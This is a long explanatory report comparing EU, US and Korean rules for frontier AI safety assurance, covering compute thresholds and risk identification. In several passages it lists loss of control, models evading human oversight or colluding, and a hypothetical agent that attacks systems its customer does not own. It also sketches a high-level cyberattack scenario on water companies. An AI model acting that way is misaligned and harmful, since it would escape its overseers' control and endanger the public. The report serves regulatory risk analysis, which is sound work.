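# Safety assurance for frontier AI: identifying, evaluating, mitigating and managing risk under EU, US and Korean rules

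## What safety assurance means and which documents set it out

Safety assurance for frontier AI means making a model's risk acceptable and giving other people grounds to believe that it is. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of current capability. It can write code, answer scientific questions and operate other software, and other companies build it into their products. Laws usually identify these models by the amount of computation used to train them. The European Union, several American states and South Korea now have rules or guidance for frontier developers. These rules and guidance all follow, more or less closely, a sequence of steps already established in risk management in other industries.

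Suppose a company has trained a model that writes and repairs software better than its earlier models, and plans to release it in two months. The same skill could help an intruder. The company's staff first write down who might misuse the model and how. For example, a small criminal group with modest technical knowledge might want to shut down a regional hospital network. To find out how much the model would help such a group, the staff remove its training to refuse harmful requests, give it the tools an attacker would have, and have it try to break into practice networks. From the results and what they know about such attacks, they estimate how likely an attack becomes and how much damage it would do.

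Months earlier, before anyone knew how the model would perform, the company had decided not to release any model that could take an amateur through a complete intrusion unless strong safeguards were in place. The new model exceeds that limit, so the company trains it to refuse such work, filters its inputs and outputs, gives only vetted security firms access to the full version, and tests it again, this time with people paid to get round the safeguards. If the risk now meets the criteria, the company releases the model. Staff keep monitoring how people use it, because somebody may find a way past the filter. They also have to record all these steps and their reasons for a regulator or an outside evaluator, because without that record people outside the company have little reason to think the model is safe, even if it is.

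### The sequence behind the rules

This example follows the order of work in ISO 31000, *Risk management* (2018), the general guideline on risk from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies. An organisation first sets its scope, context and criteria, meaning how much of each kind of risk it will accept. It then identifies risks, analyses them, and compares the results with the criteria. Risks that don't meet the criteria need treatment, ISO's word for whatever the organisation does about them. Monitoring, consultation and record-keeping continue throughout. The guideline is short and applies to any organisation in any industry. ISO confirmed the 2018 edition in 2023 and has since listed it for revision. A company can claim to follow ISO 31000 but cannot be certified to it.

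The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) is the European text that comes closest to this sequence. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out a full process in four steps. The developer identifies its model's systemic risks (the EU's term for large-scale risks specific to the most advanced models), analyses each one, and determines whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and starts again at identification. The developer must complete this process at least once before it puts the model on the market. Between full assessments, it runs lighter tests at trigger points set in advance, for instance after a given amount of training, and it monitors the model once it is on the market. The Code's glossary definition of systemic risk management differs by only a few words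 from ISO's definition of risk management, "coordinated activities to direct and control an organization with regard to risk".

In the United States the nearest equivalent is a draft from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) divides the work into seven objectives:

1. identify potential misuse risk
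2. plan to manage it
3. protect the model from unauthorised access
4. measure the risk
5. mitigate it before deployment
6. monitor and respond to misuse
7. disclose the practices

Nearly everything in ISO 31000 has a counterpart here, though none of the seven titles mentions deciding whether the risk is acceptable. South Korea's guideline has a shorter list: risk identification, evaluation, mitigation and management.

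A shared order of work leaves many questions open, including what counts as a risk. ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect, good or bad, of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives. A lawsuit the organisation might win or lose fits this definition. The AI rules, however, are about harm to other people. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues therefore keep the stages of ISO 31000 in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), but take the content of those stages mainly from ISO/IEC Guide 51, a safety standard that defines risk by the probability and severity of harm. They also prefer "mitigation" to "treatment", because treatment includes transferring a risk to somebody else. In the hospital example, an insurance policy would protect the developer's finances but not the patients.

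The sequence also doesn't supply the criteria for accepting a risk, so a developer could complete every stage properly and still accept one that most people outside the company would refuse. In *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025) write that the international standards have a mature vocabulary and decades of use in high-stakes sectors, but are often abstract, slow to change and not designed with frontier AI in mind.

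### Two meanings of "evaluation"

The word "evaluation" causes more confusion than any other term. In ISO 31000, "risk evaluation" means judging a risk by comparing it with the criteria. Among AI developers, an evaluation (often just "eval") is a test, such as a set of exam questions, a practice network to break into, or a trial in which volunteers attempt a task with and without the model. When a company announces that it has completed its evaluations, it has normally finished testing but may not have decided anything yet.

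The Code uses separate terms for the two. "Model evaluation" is a technique that a developer can use at any stage of the assessment, while the judgment is called the "acceptance determination". "Assessment" is the broader term and covers identification, analysis and the acceptance determination. In the example, the finding that the model broke into seven of ten practice networks would be the result of a model evaluation. Whether seven is too many is decided in the acceptance determination, and further testing cannot answer that question unless somebody has set a limit beforehand.

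Commentators use "evaluation" less carefully. In July 2025, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) summarised the Code's analysis stage as a duty to "evaluate and analyze" risks, which does not clearly use the word in either of the two senses. English accounts of the Korean drafts are also imprecise, calling the same step "assessment" in the summary of one document and "evaluation" in the summary of another.

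### What "EU standards" are

"Safety assurance" can refer to a statute, a voluntary code, or technical standards that are mostly still in preparation. These differ greatly in legal force.

The EU statute is the AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689), which binds companies across the Union. Article 55 places four duties on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk (a "provider" is the company that develops a model and puts it on the market). As CSET summarises them, providers must perform model evaluations, assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and secure the model and its physical infrastructure. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. The Act requires developers to assess systemic risks but contains very little detail on how to do so.

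The Code is meant to fill that gap. Independent experts drafted it, and the European Commission published it on 10 July 2025. The Commission and the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives, have since confirmed it as an adequate way to show compliance. The transparency and copyright chapters are for all providers of general-purpose models, while the third chapter, Safety and Security, is only for the few with the most advanced models. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, that chapter's chairs said they had about 5 to 15 providers in mind and hoped the text could become a starting point for global standards.

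Signing the Code is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page lists 21 signatories to the whole Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, while xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta announced in 2025 that it would not sign. A company that does not sign has the same duties under Article 55 and must show in another way that it meets them.

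Under the Code's own text, adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act. The European Commission's *General FAQ* reserves the presumption of conformity for harmonised standards, which are technical standards that the Commission orders from the European standards bodies and then cites in the EU's Official Journal. If a product meets such a standard, the authorities must show that it breaks the law. CSET wrote that the Code also offers a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will take adherence as proof of compliance, but the Code's text supports the Commission's reading. Signatories gain a recognised way to demonstrate compliance and have less paperwork, but the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models, can still find that they have fallen short.

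No harmonised standard yet gives frontier developers that stronger protection. The ten areas on the European Commission's list, from risk management to cybersecurity, all concern high-risk AI systems, which the Act regulates mainly according to how people use them, for example in hiring. Work on those standards is also late. In October 2025 the two standards bodies in charge adopted exceptional measures to have the key texts ready by the last quarter of 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). They adopted one text, on quality management, on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act* (2026). Adoption does not itself create the presumption, because the Commission still has to review the standard and cite it. In practice, "the EU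 standard" for frontier models therefore means Article 55 read together with the Code.

### What "US standards" are

American documents divide more simply, into federal guidance that nobody has to follow and state laws that developers do.

The oldest guidance is NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023 for any organisation that builds or uses AI. It groups the work under four functions. Govern covers the organisation's policies, responsibilities and habits. Map establishes what a system is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong. Ziosi and colleagues note that this includes specifying why the organisation is developing the system and which settings will matter. Measure covers analysis and testing. Manage covers deciding how to respond to each risk, carrying out the response and monitoring afterwards. Map, Measure and Manage correspond roughly to risk identification,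 analysis and treatment, while Govern applies to all three. An unsigned web guide, *NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF)*, reported in April 2026 that a revision was under way but that version 1.0 was still the published version.

NIST released the final version of its companion for generative AI, the Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1), on 26 July 2024, according to the law firm Akin's *NIST Releases and Updates Five AI Resources* (2024). The profile applies the four functions to systems that produce text, images and other content. It does not single out frontier models.

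The draft with the seven objectives, AI 800-1, does come close to singling them out. It is mainly for the initial developers of "dual-use foundation models", broadly trained models that could perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health. It is narrower than the Code because it covers only deliberate misuse, not accidental harm. It also counts only the risk that a model adds to what a malicious person could already do without it. NIST acknowledges that some objectives may not be achievable with current science and that safeguards are often brittle.

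AI 800-1 remains the most detailed federal account of how a developer should handle misuse of a frontier model, but it is unfinished and its status is weak. NIST issued a first draft in July 2024 and a second in January 2025, and closed comments on 15 March 2025. In December 2025, Digital Policy Alert's tracker entry *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* still listed it as in consultation. The draft also cites Executive Order 14110 as part of its basis, but President Trump revoked that order within days of the second draft's release.

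In the US, binding obligations come from the states. New York has the RAISE Act, Illinois has SB 315, and California has SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce "catastrophic risk", a narrower term than the EU's "systemic risk". It leaves much of the procedure to the developer, so the risk-management sequence enters the law partly through companies' own frameworks. A few developers had begun writing such frameworks in 2023, and more followed after AI companies made commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. However, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) counted six signatories that had published none.

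### The Korean guideline

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. Article 32 requires operators of "high-performance AI", the common name for systems above a very high threshold of training computation, to identify and reduce risks and to prepare for accidents. The Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT), which enforces the Act, released a draft guideline on this duty on 17 September 2025. *Publication of Draft Public Notices and Guidelines under the Framework Act* (2025), released that month by the Seoul law firm Bae, Kim & Lee, says the draft gives guidance on each step "with reference to EU and U.S. standards to facilitate global regulatory alignment". The standards available to the Korean drafters differ widely in legal force and detail: Article 55 of the EU AI Act is binding but terse, the EU code is detailed but companies may decline to sign it, and the American guidance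 is voluntary and in part still a draft.

| Document | Date | Legal force | Addressee |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 31000 | 2018 | Voluntary guideline, no certification | Any organisation |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Adopted 2024, applies since August 2025 | Binding | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk |
| The Code, Safety and Security chapter | July 2025 | Voluntary, not conclusive evidence of compliance | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk |
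| European harmonised standards for the AI Act | In preparation; quality management text adopted July 2026 | Voluntary; presumption of conformity once cited in the Official Journal | Providers of high-risk AI systems |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 | January 2023 | Voluntary | Any organisation that builds or uses AI |
| NIST Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1) | July 2024 | Voluntary | Organisations that build or use generative AI |
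| NIST AI 800-1 | Second draft, January 2025 | Voluntary, no final version as of December 2025 | Mainly initial developers of dual-use foundation models |
| California SB 53, New York RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 | From 2025 | Binding state law | Developers of frontier models |
| Korean AI Basic Act, Article 32 | In force since January 2026 | Binding | Operators of high-performance AI |
| Korean guideline on safety assurance | Draft, September 2025 | Guidance on the duty in Article 32 | Operators of high-performance AI |

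## Which models and developers are covered

The binding rules in the EU, three American states and South Korea apply to only a few companies. All these rules select models partly by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as adding or multiplying two decimal numbers. The EU threshold is 10^25 FLOP, and the American and Korean thresholds are ten times higher, at 10^26.

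Compute is a more practical basis than capability for selecting models, because it is known much earlier. Developers reserve the chips before they begin a training run of this size, but they can test a capability only once the model exists, and competent testers can disagree about the result. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that compute also combines the size of a model and the amount of its training data in one number, so a single threshold is enough.

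### Estimating training compute

For most language models a short formula gives a good estimate:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the training compute in FLOP. N is the number of active parameters, the adjustable numbers the model uses to process each piece of text. D is the number of training tokens, the words and word fragments the model learns from. Processing a token takes about two operations per active parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

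The European Commission uses the total number of parameters only for "dense" models, in which every parameter is active for every token. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only part of the network, and the inactive part adds almost no computation.

Training a hypothetical model with 100 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes 6 × (10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. A second hypothetical model, with 400 billion active parameters and trained on 50 trillion tokens, takes 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP.

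| Rule | Compute line | 100-billion-parameter model | 400-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model with systemic risk | More than 10^25 | Over | Over |
| California, New York, Illinois | More than 10^26 | Under | Over |
| South Korea | At least 10^26 | Under | Over |

Developers can also estimate training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the training time in seconds, the peak speed of each chip and the share of that speed the chips reach. The Commission accepts either method if the provider believes the result is accurate to within 30%. The estimate for the smaller invented model is only 20% over the EU line, so the true total could be below the line, but the developer would still have to notify the Commission.

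Some English summaries of Korean law wrongly describe the threshold as a speed. Andrew Eichen, in a 2026 article for the privacy association IAPP, gives it as 10^26 floating-point operations "per second". The law firm Cooley and the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government briefing for exporters, correctly describe it as a cumulative total. Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*, a German article on the EU rules, reports that the same confusion is surprisingly common, even in official documents.

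Performing 10^26 operations in total takes far less hardware than performing 10^26 per second. Nvidia's H100 chip, used in one of the Commission's worked examples, has a peak speed of about 10^15 operations per second. Reaching 10^26 per second would take roughly 100 billion of these chips. A cluster of 20,000, running at half their peak speed, performs 10^26 operations in about four months.

### What counts towards the total

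The formula is simplest to apply to the first long training run, but developers keep training a model afterwards. They fine-tune it on narrower material and use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward. Many also train on synthetic data, which is text or other material that a model has generated.

The Commission's general rule is to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count because they change the parameters. Generating synthetic data counts too, unless the data is publicly accessible. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it has to count the compute used to generate all 100. It can leave out safety tests, failed experiments and the training of separate reward models. It can also leave out the compute used to train a larger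 "parent" model whose abilities it passes on to a smaller one, a technique called distillation.

California's shorter rule, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications", but does not mention synthetic data. A developer that used 9 × 10^25 operations on the original run and 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning exceeds the threshold. If it had used the 2 × 10^25 to generate training text instead, it could argue that it was still below the threshold. Switching from floating-point to integer operations would not reduce the total, because SB 53 counts both.

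Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the Illinois definitions closely track those of California and New York, so the same gap probably exists there. Bae, Kim & Lee say South Korea's draft guideline covers the timing, components and calculation method of the count, but they do not give the rules themselves.

### How the EU test works

The EU's safety rules for frontier AI apply to general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has these capabilities, but compute is only evidence of them. Specialised models are not covered, however much compute was used to train them. The Commission gives the examples of a model that only transcribes speech and one that only plays chess. As a rough guide, it treats a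 model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, or generate images or video from text.

A provider should estimate a model's total training compute before the main training run begins. If the estimate exceeds the threshold, the provider has two weeks to notify the Commission and must report the figure and the method used to calculate it. A provider whose estimate is below the threshold must keep counting, because further training after release counts towards the same model's total and could push it over the threshold.

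The provider can use the notification to argue that its model is an exception, but it bears the burden of proof. The natural evidence is actual or forecast benchmark results showing that the model lags behind the leaders. The argument should get easier to make over time for a model of a given size, because the Commission expects the standard to rise as the best models improve. Safeguards such as filtering dangerous requests do not support the argument, because they are ways of reducing the risk, which the Act requires anyway.

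Making the argument does not suspend the provider's duties. If the Commission rejects it, the duties apply from the moment the model met the condition. If the Commission accepts it, the duties end when the provider hears of the decision. In that case, the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel that advises it. To do so, the Commission must find that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, but it must give new reasons.

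The systemic-risk duties apply even if a provider releases its model under an open-source licence or is based outside Europe. According to the European Commission's FAQ, providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025. For newer models, the Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026. The amendments to the Act that took effect in July 2026 postponed duties for high-risk systems but left those for general-purpose models in place, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*.

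### The American states

SB 53 applies to "foundation models", which are broadly trained, general in their output and adaptable to many tasks. Anyone who trains one using more than 10^26 operations, or starts training one intending to use that many, is a "frontier developer". A frontier developer is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

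Large frontier developers have the most duties under SB 53. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments. A smaller frontier developer must publish basic facts about each new model, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Because affiliates' revenue counts, a rich company can't avoid the large developers' duties by putting its laboratory in a small subsidiary. But even a company earning $100 billion a year has no duties under SB 53 if all its models are below the compute threshold.

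New York's RAISE Act originally covered models with more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million in compute costs, as well as models distilled from them at a cost of more than $5 million, according to A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amended version on 27 March 2026, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amendment defines large developers by revenue instead of compute, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

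Summaries of New York's RAISE Act differ on whether the final version kept the $100 million cost test. The National Law Review includes it alongside the new $500 million revenue threshold. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* treats it as part of the original bill and reports that the final version follows California on which models it covers. MultiState is probably right, because it was describing the bill that contained the amendments, while the National Law Review was writing before they passed.

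Illinois uses the same two thresholds. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* gives the compute threshold as more than 10^26 operations, and Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the revenue threshold as $500 million. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, though many of its duties begin in 2028. The compute figure predates all the state laws, and McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that it matches the reporting threshold in the now-revoked Executive Order 14110.

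### South Korea's three conditions

In South Korea, a system counts as high-performance AI only if its cumulative training compute is at least 10^26 FLOP, it uses state-of-the-art technology, and it is capable of wide and significant effects on people's lives, safety or fundamental rights. The larger invented model meets the compute threshold, but its developer would still have to consider the other two conditions.

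According to Eichen, the safety duties fall on the developer that trained the system, not on companies that only offer services with it. The duties also cover foreign developers whose systems may affect users in Korea, and they apply regardless of revenue. Separately, foreign companies without a Korean address must appoint a local representative if, for example, their total annual revenue exceeds one trillion won (about $660 million).

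### When somebody else modifies the model

Most companies that build on a frontier model did not train it. Suppose a bank fine-tunes the whole 400-billion-parameter model on ten billion tokens of its own documents. The formula gives 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP for this, one five-thousandth of the compute used in the original training.

In the EU, the bank would almost certainly not become a provider. Under the Commission's test, it would become one only if its modification significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative criterion is that the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For this model, a third is 4 × 10^25. If the bank neither knew the original figure nor could estimate it, the threshold would instead be a third of 10^25, about 3.3 × 10^24, and the bank's compute would still be far below it.

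A company that exceeds the limit when modifying a systemic-risk model takes on the systemic-risk duties for the modified version and must notify the Commission. The Commission reasons that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee what so much additional training will do. It concedes that few modifications reach the limit today.

The criterion can miss harmful changes, because fine-tuning an open model to stop refusing dangerous requests usually takes very little computation. The guidelines leave some room to cover such cases because the one-third threshold is only indicative, although the European Commission's FAQ presents it more like a fixed rule.

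Eichen lists several kinds of change that are relevant under the Korean approach: fine-tuning that alters a system's scope or risk profile, changes to its architecture, integration with a high-impact AI system (one used in a sensitive field such as lending), and changes of setting that expand its use. His list also includes "retaining" at least a third of the parameters. Read literally, this would cover nearly every fine-tuned model, because fine-tuning normally keeps the whole network. The intended word is probably "retraining", but confirming that requires the Korean text.

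Even then, the Korean threshold would be a third of the parameters, while the EU threshold would be a third of the compute. The bank adjusted every parameter, so it could become responsible in Korea after a modification that used far less compute than the EU threshold. Using the model to decide on loans might also make it responsible in Korea, even without further training.

SB 53 has no separate rule for those who modify an existing model. It defines a frontier developer as a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to exceed the threshold. The bank is not a frontier developer under that wording, because the original developer did nearly all the computation.

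### Is compute a good proxy for risk?

Reliable public figures for training compute are scarce. Digital Magazin cites an estimate by the Austrian regulator RTR of about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for Llama 3 405B, Meta's open model with 405 billion parameters. By the formula, this corresponds to roughly 15.6 trillion training tokens. That estimate puts the model well over the EU threshold and well under the others. The developers of closed models such as GPT-4 and Gemini have not published exact totals, so outsiders depend on estimates.

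The EU threshold is also becoming outdated. Luca Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (April 2026) that it reflected the technology of two and a half years earlier and that tens of models were likely to pass it within months. Experts and EU governments had asked for an update. The Commission can change the threshold but had not yet committed to doing so. If the threshold stays the same, more and more providers will have to notify the Commission and then argue that their models are nowhere near the frontier.

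Missing a dangerous model is the more serious error. Digital Magazin argues that compute alone is a poor measure of capability, because an efficient design can acquire more dangerous abilities than a wasteful one trained with more compute. Distillation makes this worse, since the EU's compute count leaves out the parent model's training. New York's original clause on distilled models addressed this directly, but that clause is presumably gone if the final text adopts California's definition.

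The Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities, but defends it as the most suitable approach at present. The usual defence is that compute is only a filter to determine who has to assess a model, and the assessment then determines whether the risk is acceptable. A harmless model that exceeds the threshold creates some unnecessary work for its developer, which is tolerable if the filter rarely misses a dangerous model.

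This defence works better for the EU than for the other regimes. If a small distilled model turned out to be as good at breaking into hospital networks as the best large ones, the Commission could designate it. Korea's extra conditions can only exclude models above the threshold, so they couldn't bring this one in. SB 53 also has no way to add individual models, although California's legislature acknowledged in the statute that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk.

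California's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions each year and recommend whether to update them. It must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law applies to them and whether outsiders can verify that it does. Its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, and any change would need new legislation.

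## Identifying the risks a model could pose

Once a law covers a model, its developer has to list the harms it will assess. Nobody will test for a harm missing from that list or set a limit on it. The EU's Code gives developers a procedure for building the list but leaves the result open. California's SB 53 names only three kinds of event. US federal guidance and the Korean guidelines name broad kinds of problem and set no minimum size for them.

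A hypothetical AI agent finds vulnerabilities in software. A customer gives it a program's source code, and the agent searches for flaws, writes an exploit (code that uses a flaw to break in) to prove that each one is real, and proposes a repair. In the ISO vocabulary that Ziosi and colleagues use, the agent's skill at writing exploits is a risk source, a break-in at a water company would be an event, and the loss of clean water would be a consequence. A filter that blocks suspicious requests is a control. Developers need all four elements to describe a risk properly, though most methods reveal several at once.

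### The EU procedure

The procedure is in Commitment 2 and Appendix 1 of the Code. Developers first list possible risks of five types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. They have to draw on examples that range from major accidents and attacks on infrastructure to discrimination, loss of privacy, environmental damage and concentration of power. They also have to consider general research, what they know about the model and similar ones (including near misses), and anything relevant that the AI Office or its scientific panel has told them.

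They then examine the nature of each candidate. Three characteristics are essential, and all three come from the AI Act's definition of systemic risk:

- The risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, those of the most advanced models.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market. This sounds commercial, but under the Act the impact can come from harm to health, safety or rights.
- The impact can spread at scale along the value chain, through the companies that build on the model and their customers.

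Six further characteristics count towards the judgment. A risk is more likely to be systemic if it grows with the model's capabilities or its number of users, develops faster than people can respond, sets off other risks, is hard to reverse, or lets a few people do disproportionate damage. The Code does not assign weights to these characteristics or set a minimum number that must be present.

Developers also look at where each risk comes from. Appendix 1 lists 14 capabilities (what a model can do), such as long-term planning and evading human oversight. It also lists 10 propensities (what a model tends to do), such as discriminatory bias, disregard for the law and collusion with other models. Another 13 entries cover affordances (what the model's setting allows it to do) and other circumstances, including access to tools, the number of users and how easily someone can remove the safeguards.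 None of these lists is exhaustive.

After this examination, the developer keeps the candidates that are systemic. It then adds four risks regardless of the outcome:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** the model helps cause attacks or accidents, for example by making such weapons much easier to design or obtain.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
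- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model helps somebody distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

A developer whose model is very poor at chemistry therefore still has to analyse the risk of chemical weapons, though the model's weakness may make that analysis short.

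### From candidate to scenario

For the vulnerability-finding agent, the first steps might produce these results:

| Candidate | Type of risk | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unskilled attackers use the agent to break into widely used software | Public security | Kept, under cyber offence | Always on the list |
| The agent attacks systems that its customer doesn't own | Safety | Kept, under loss of control | Always on the list |
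| The agent's repairs put the same hidden weakness into thousands of products | Society as a whole | Kept, as an additional risk | Customers trust only a very capable agent to repair code unsupervised, and shared software spreads the weakness |
| The agent reports flaws that don't exist, and volunteers who maintain free software waste weeks on them | Society as a whole | Dropped | Weaker models make the same mistake |
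| The agent copies personal data that it finds in a customer's files | Fundamental rights | Dropped, with some doubt | Ordinary software can do the same, though an agent that roams freely may find far more |

The open part of the procedure is for cases like the faulty repairs. Nobody attacks anything and the agent does what its customer asked, so none of the four fixed risks clearly covers the case. The personal data risk is harder to decide, and another developer with the same product could reasonably keep it.

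Considering the sources of risk can change the assessment even when the model stays the same. Suppose the company lets each customer run a thousand copies of the agent at once instead of one. The agent is no better at finding flaws, but a small group of attackers can now search a thousand programs in the time it took to search one.

The developer next writes scenarios for each risk on the list. The Code is brief on this point: it requires "appropriate" scenarios, in number and in level of detail, and defines one as a scenario in which a systemic risk might materialise. What goes into them is up to the developer. For the first candidate, a useful one might read:

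> Four people who can program but have never found a new vulnerability open paid accounts in the name of an invented security firm. They give the agent the code of a remote-access program that 200 European water companies use, and ask for a routine security test. After nine days the agent finds an unknown flaw and writes a working exploit. The account check and the request filter both fail because the work looks legitimate. The group breaks into 60 of the companies in one weekend, before the vendor can release a patch, and locks operators out of their control systems. Eleven towns lose safe drinking water for up to six days, and several hundred people become seriously ill.

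Other people can check nearly every sentence of this scenario, whereas "Criminals use the agent to attack infrastructure" is too vague to check. Testers can find out whether the agent discovers flaws in programs of that size and whether the filter detects this. Security experts can judge whether four such people could have managed without the agent, and engineers at a water company can say what happens when the operators are locked out.

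A vague scenario can also save a developer work later. Under the Code, a developer doesn't have to give outside evaluators free access to a new model after release if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. One condition is that the developer foresees no materially different scenario for the new model. If the old scenario was only that criminals attack infrastructure, the developer will rarely foresee a different one. The other conditions, on benchmark scores and known differences between the models, reduce this problem, but the AI Office should still read the scenarios closely.

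One scenario per risk is rarely enough. The company would want another in which a foreign intelligence service steals the model, and another in which the attackers use a customer's stolen password. According to Ziosi and colleagues, organisations commonly record the results in a risk register, which should also include the scope, assumptions, methods and a history of changes. The history matters for the personal data in the table because the reason for dropping it could become invalid after the next upgrade.

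### How the American and Korean definitions differ

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by size and by kind of event. In the text that AGORA reproduces, the risk must be foreseeable and material, and the model must materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must also arise from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

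1. It provides expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
2. It acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", and its conduct is either a cyberattack or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
3. It evades the control of its developer or user.

The statute excludes information that is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. It also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from the model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to that harm.

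The water scenario has enough victims but probably still falls outside the definition, because four people chose the target and launched the attack, so it did not happen without human oversight. The agent arguably worked unsupervised for nine days, but finding a flaw in code that a customer supplied isn't in itself an attack. If the same four people had asked for expert help with a nerve agent, their supervision would have made no difference, because the weapons clause doesn't require a lack of human oversight. The agent that attacks systems its customer doesn't own could meet the second or third description if the harm were large enough. The faulty repairs don't meet any of the descriptions, however much damage they cause.

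*California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), by the law firm Goodwin, contrasts this focus with more immediate concerns such as bias, misinformation and privacy. Part of the difference is the size of individual incidents. A hiring model that treats a million applicants unfairly may do a great deal of harm without a single incident that injures anyone.

In NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, the Map function starts from how a system is used. Ziosi and colleagues note that it also includes identifying requirements such as privacy and considering social as well as technical effects. NIST's Generative AI Profile then names twelve risks: information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; confabulation (false statements made with confidence); dangerous, violent or hateful content; data privacy; environmental impacts; harmful bias;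 human-AI configuration, which includes relying on a system too much; information integrity; information security; intellectual property; obscene or abusive content; and weaknesses in the value chain. Loss of control is not among them. The invented flaw reports, which the EU procedure dropped, would stay on a list based on the profile because they are confabulation.

According to Eichen, the Korean guidelines require developers to identify systemic risks, errors, bias, security vulnerabilities and potential for misuse. Developers look for these by reviewing research and past incidents and by red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail or misbehave. The relevant harms are those to life, safety and fundamental rights, with no minimum number of casualties. "Errors" is broad enough to include both the invented reports and the faulty repairs. Developers must update their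 assessments every quarter, so in principle a newly discovered risk should not go unrecorded for long.

| | EU Code | California SB 53 | NIST Generative AI Profile | Korean guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Always on the list | Only if it amounts to a listed event, such as large-scale fraud by an unsupervised model | Partly, under information integrity | Not named, but may count as misuse |
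| Bias | Candidate; stays if systemic | No | Yes | Yes |
| Privacy | Candidate; stays if systemic | No | Yes | Exposure of personal data is an example of a safety incident |
| Loss of control | Always on the list | Yes, above the casualty or damage figure | Not one of the twelve | An example of a safety incident |
| Internal use | Yes, since "use" includes the developer's own | Yes, with a separate duty to assess it | No separate category | No separate category, but the duty covers the whole lifecycle |

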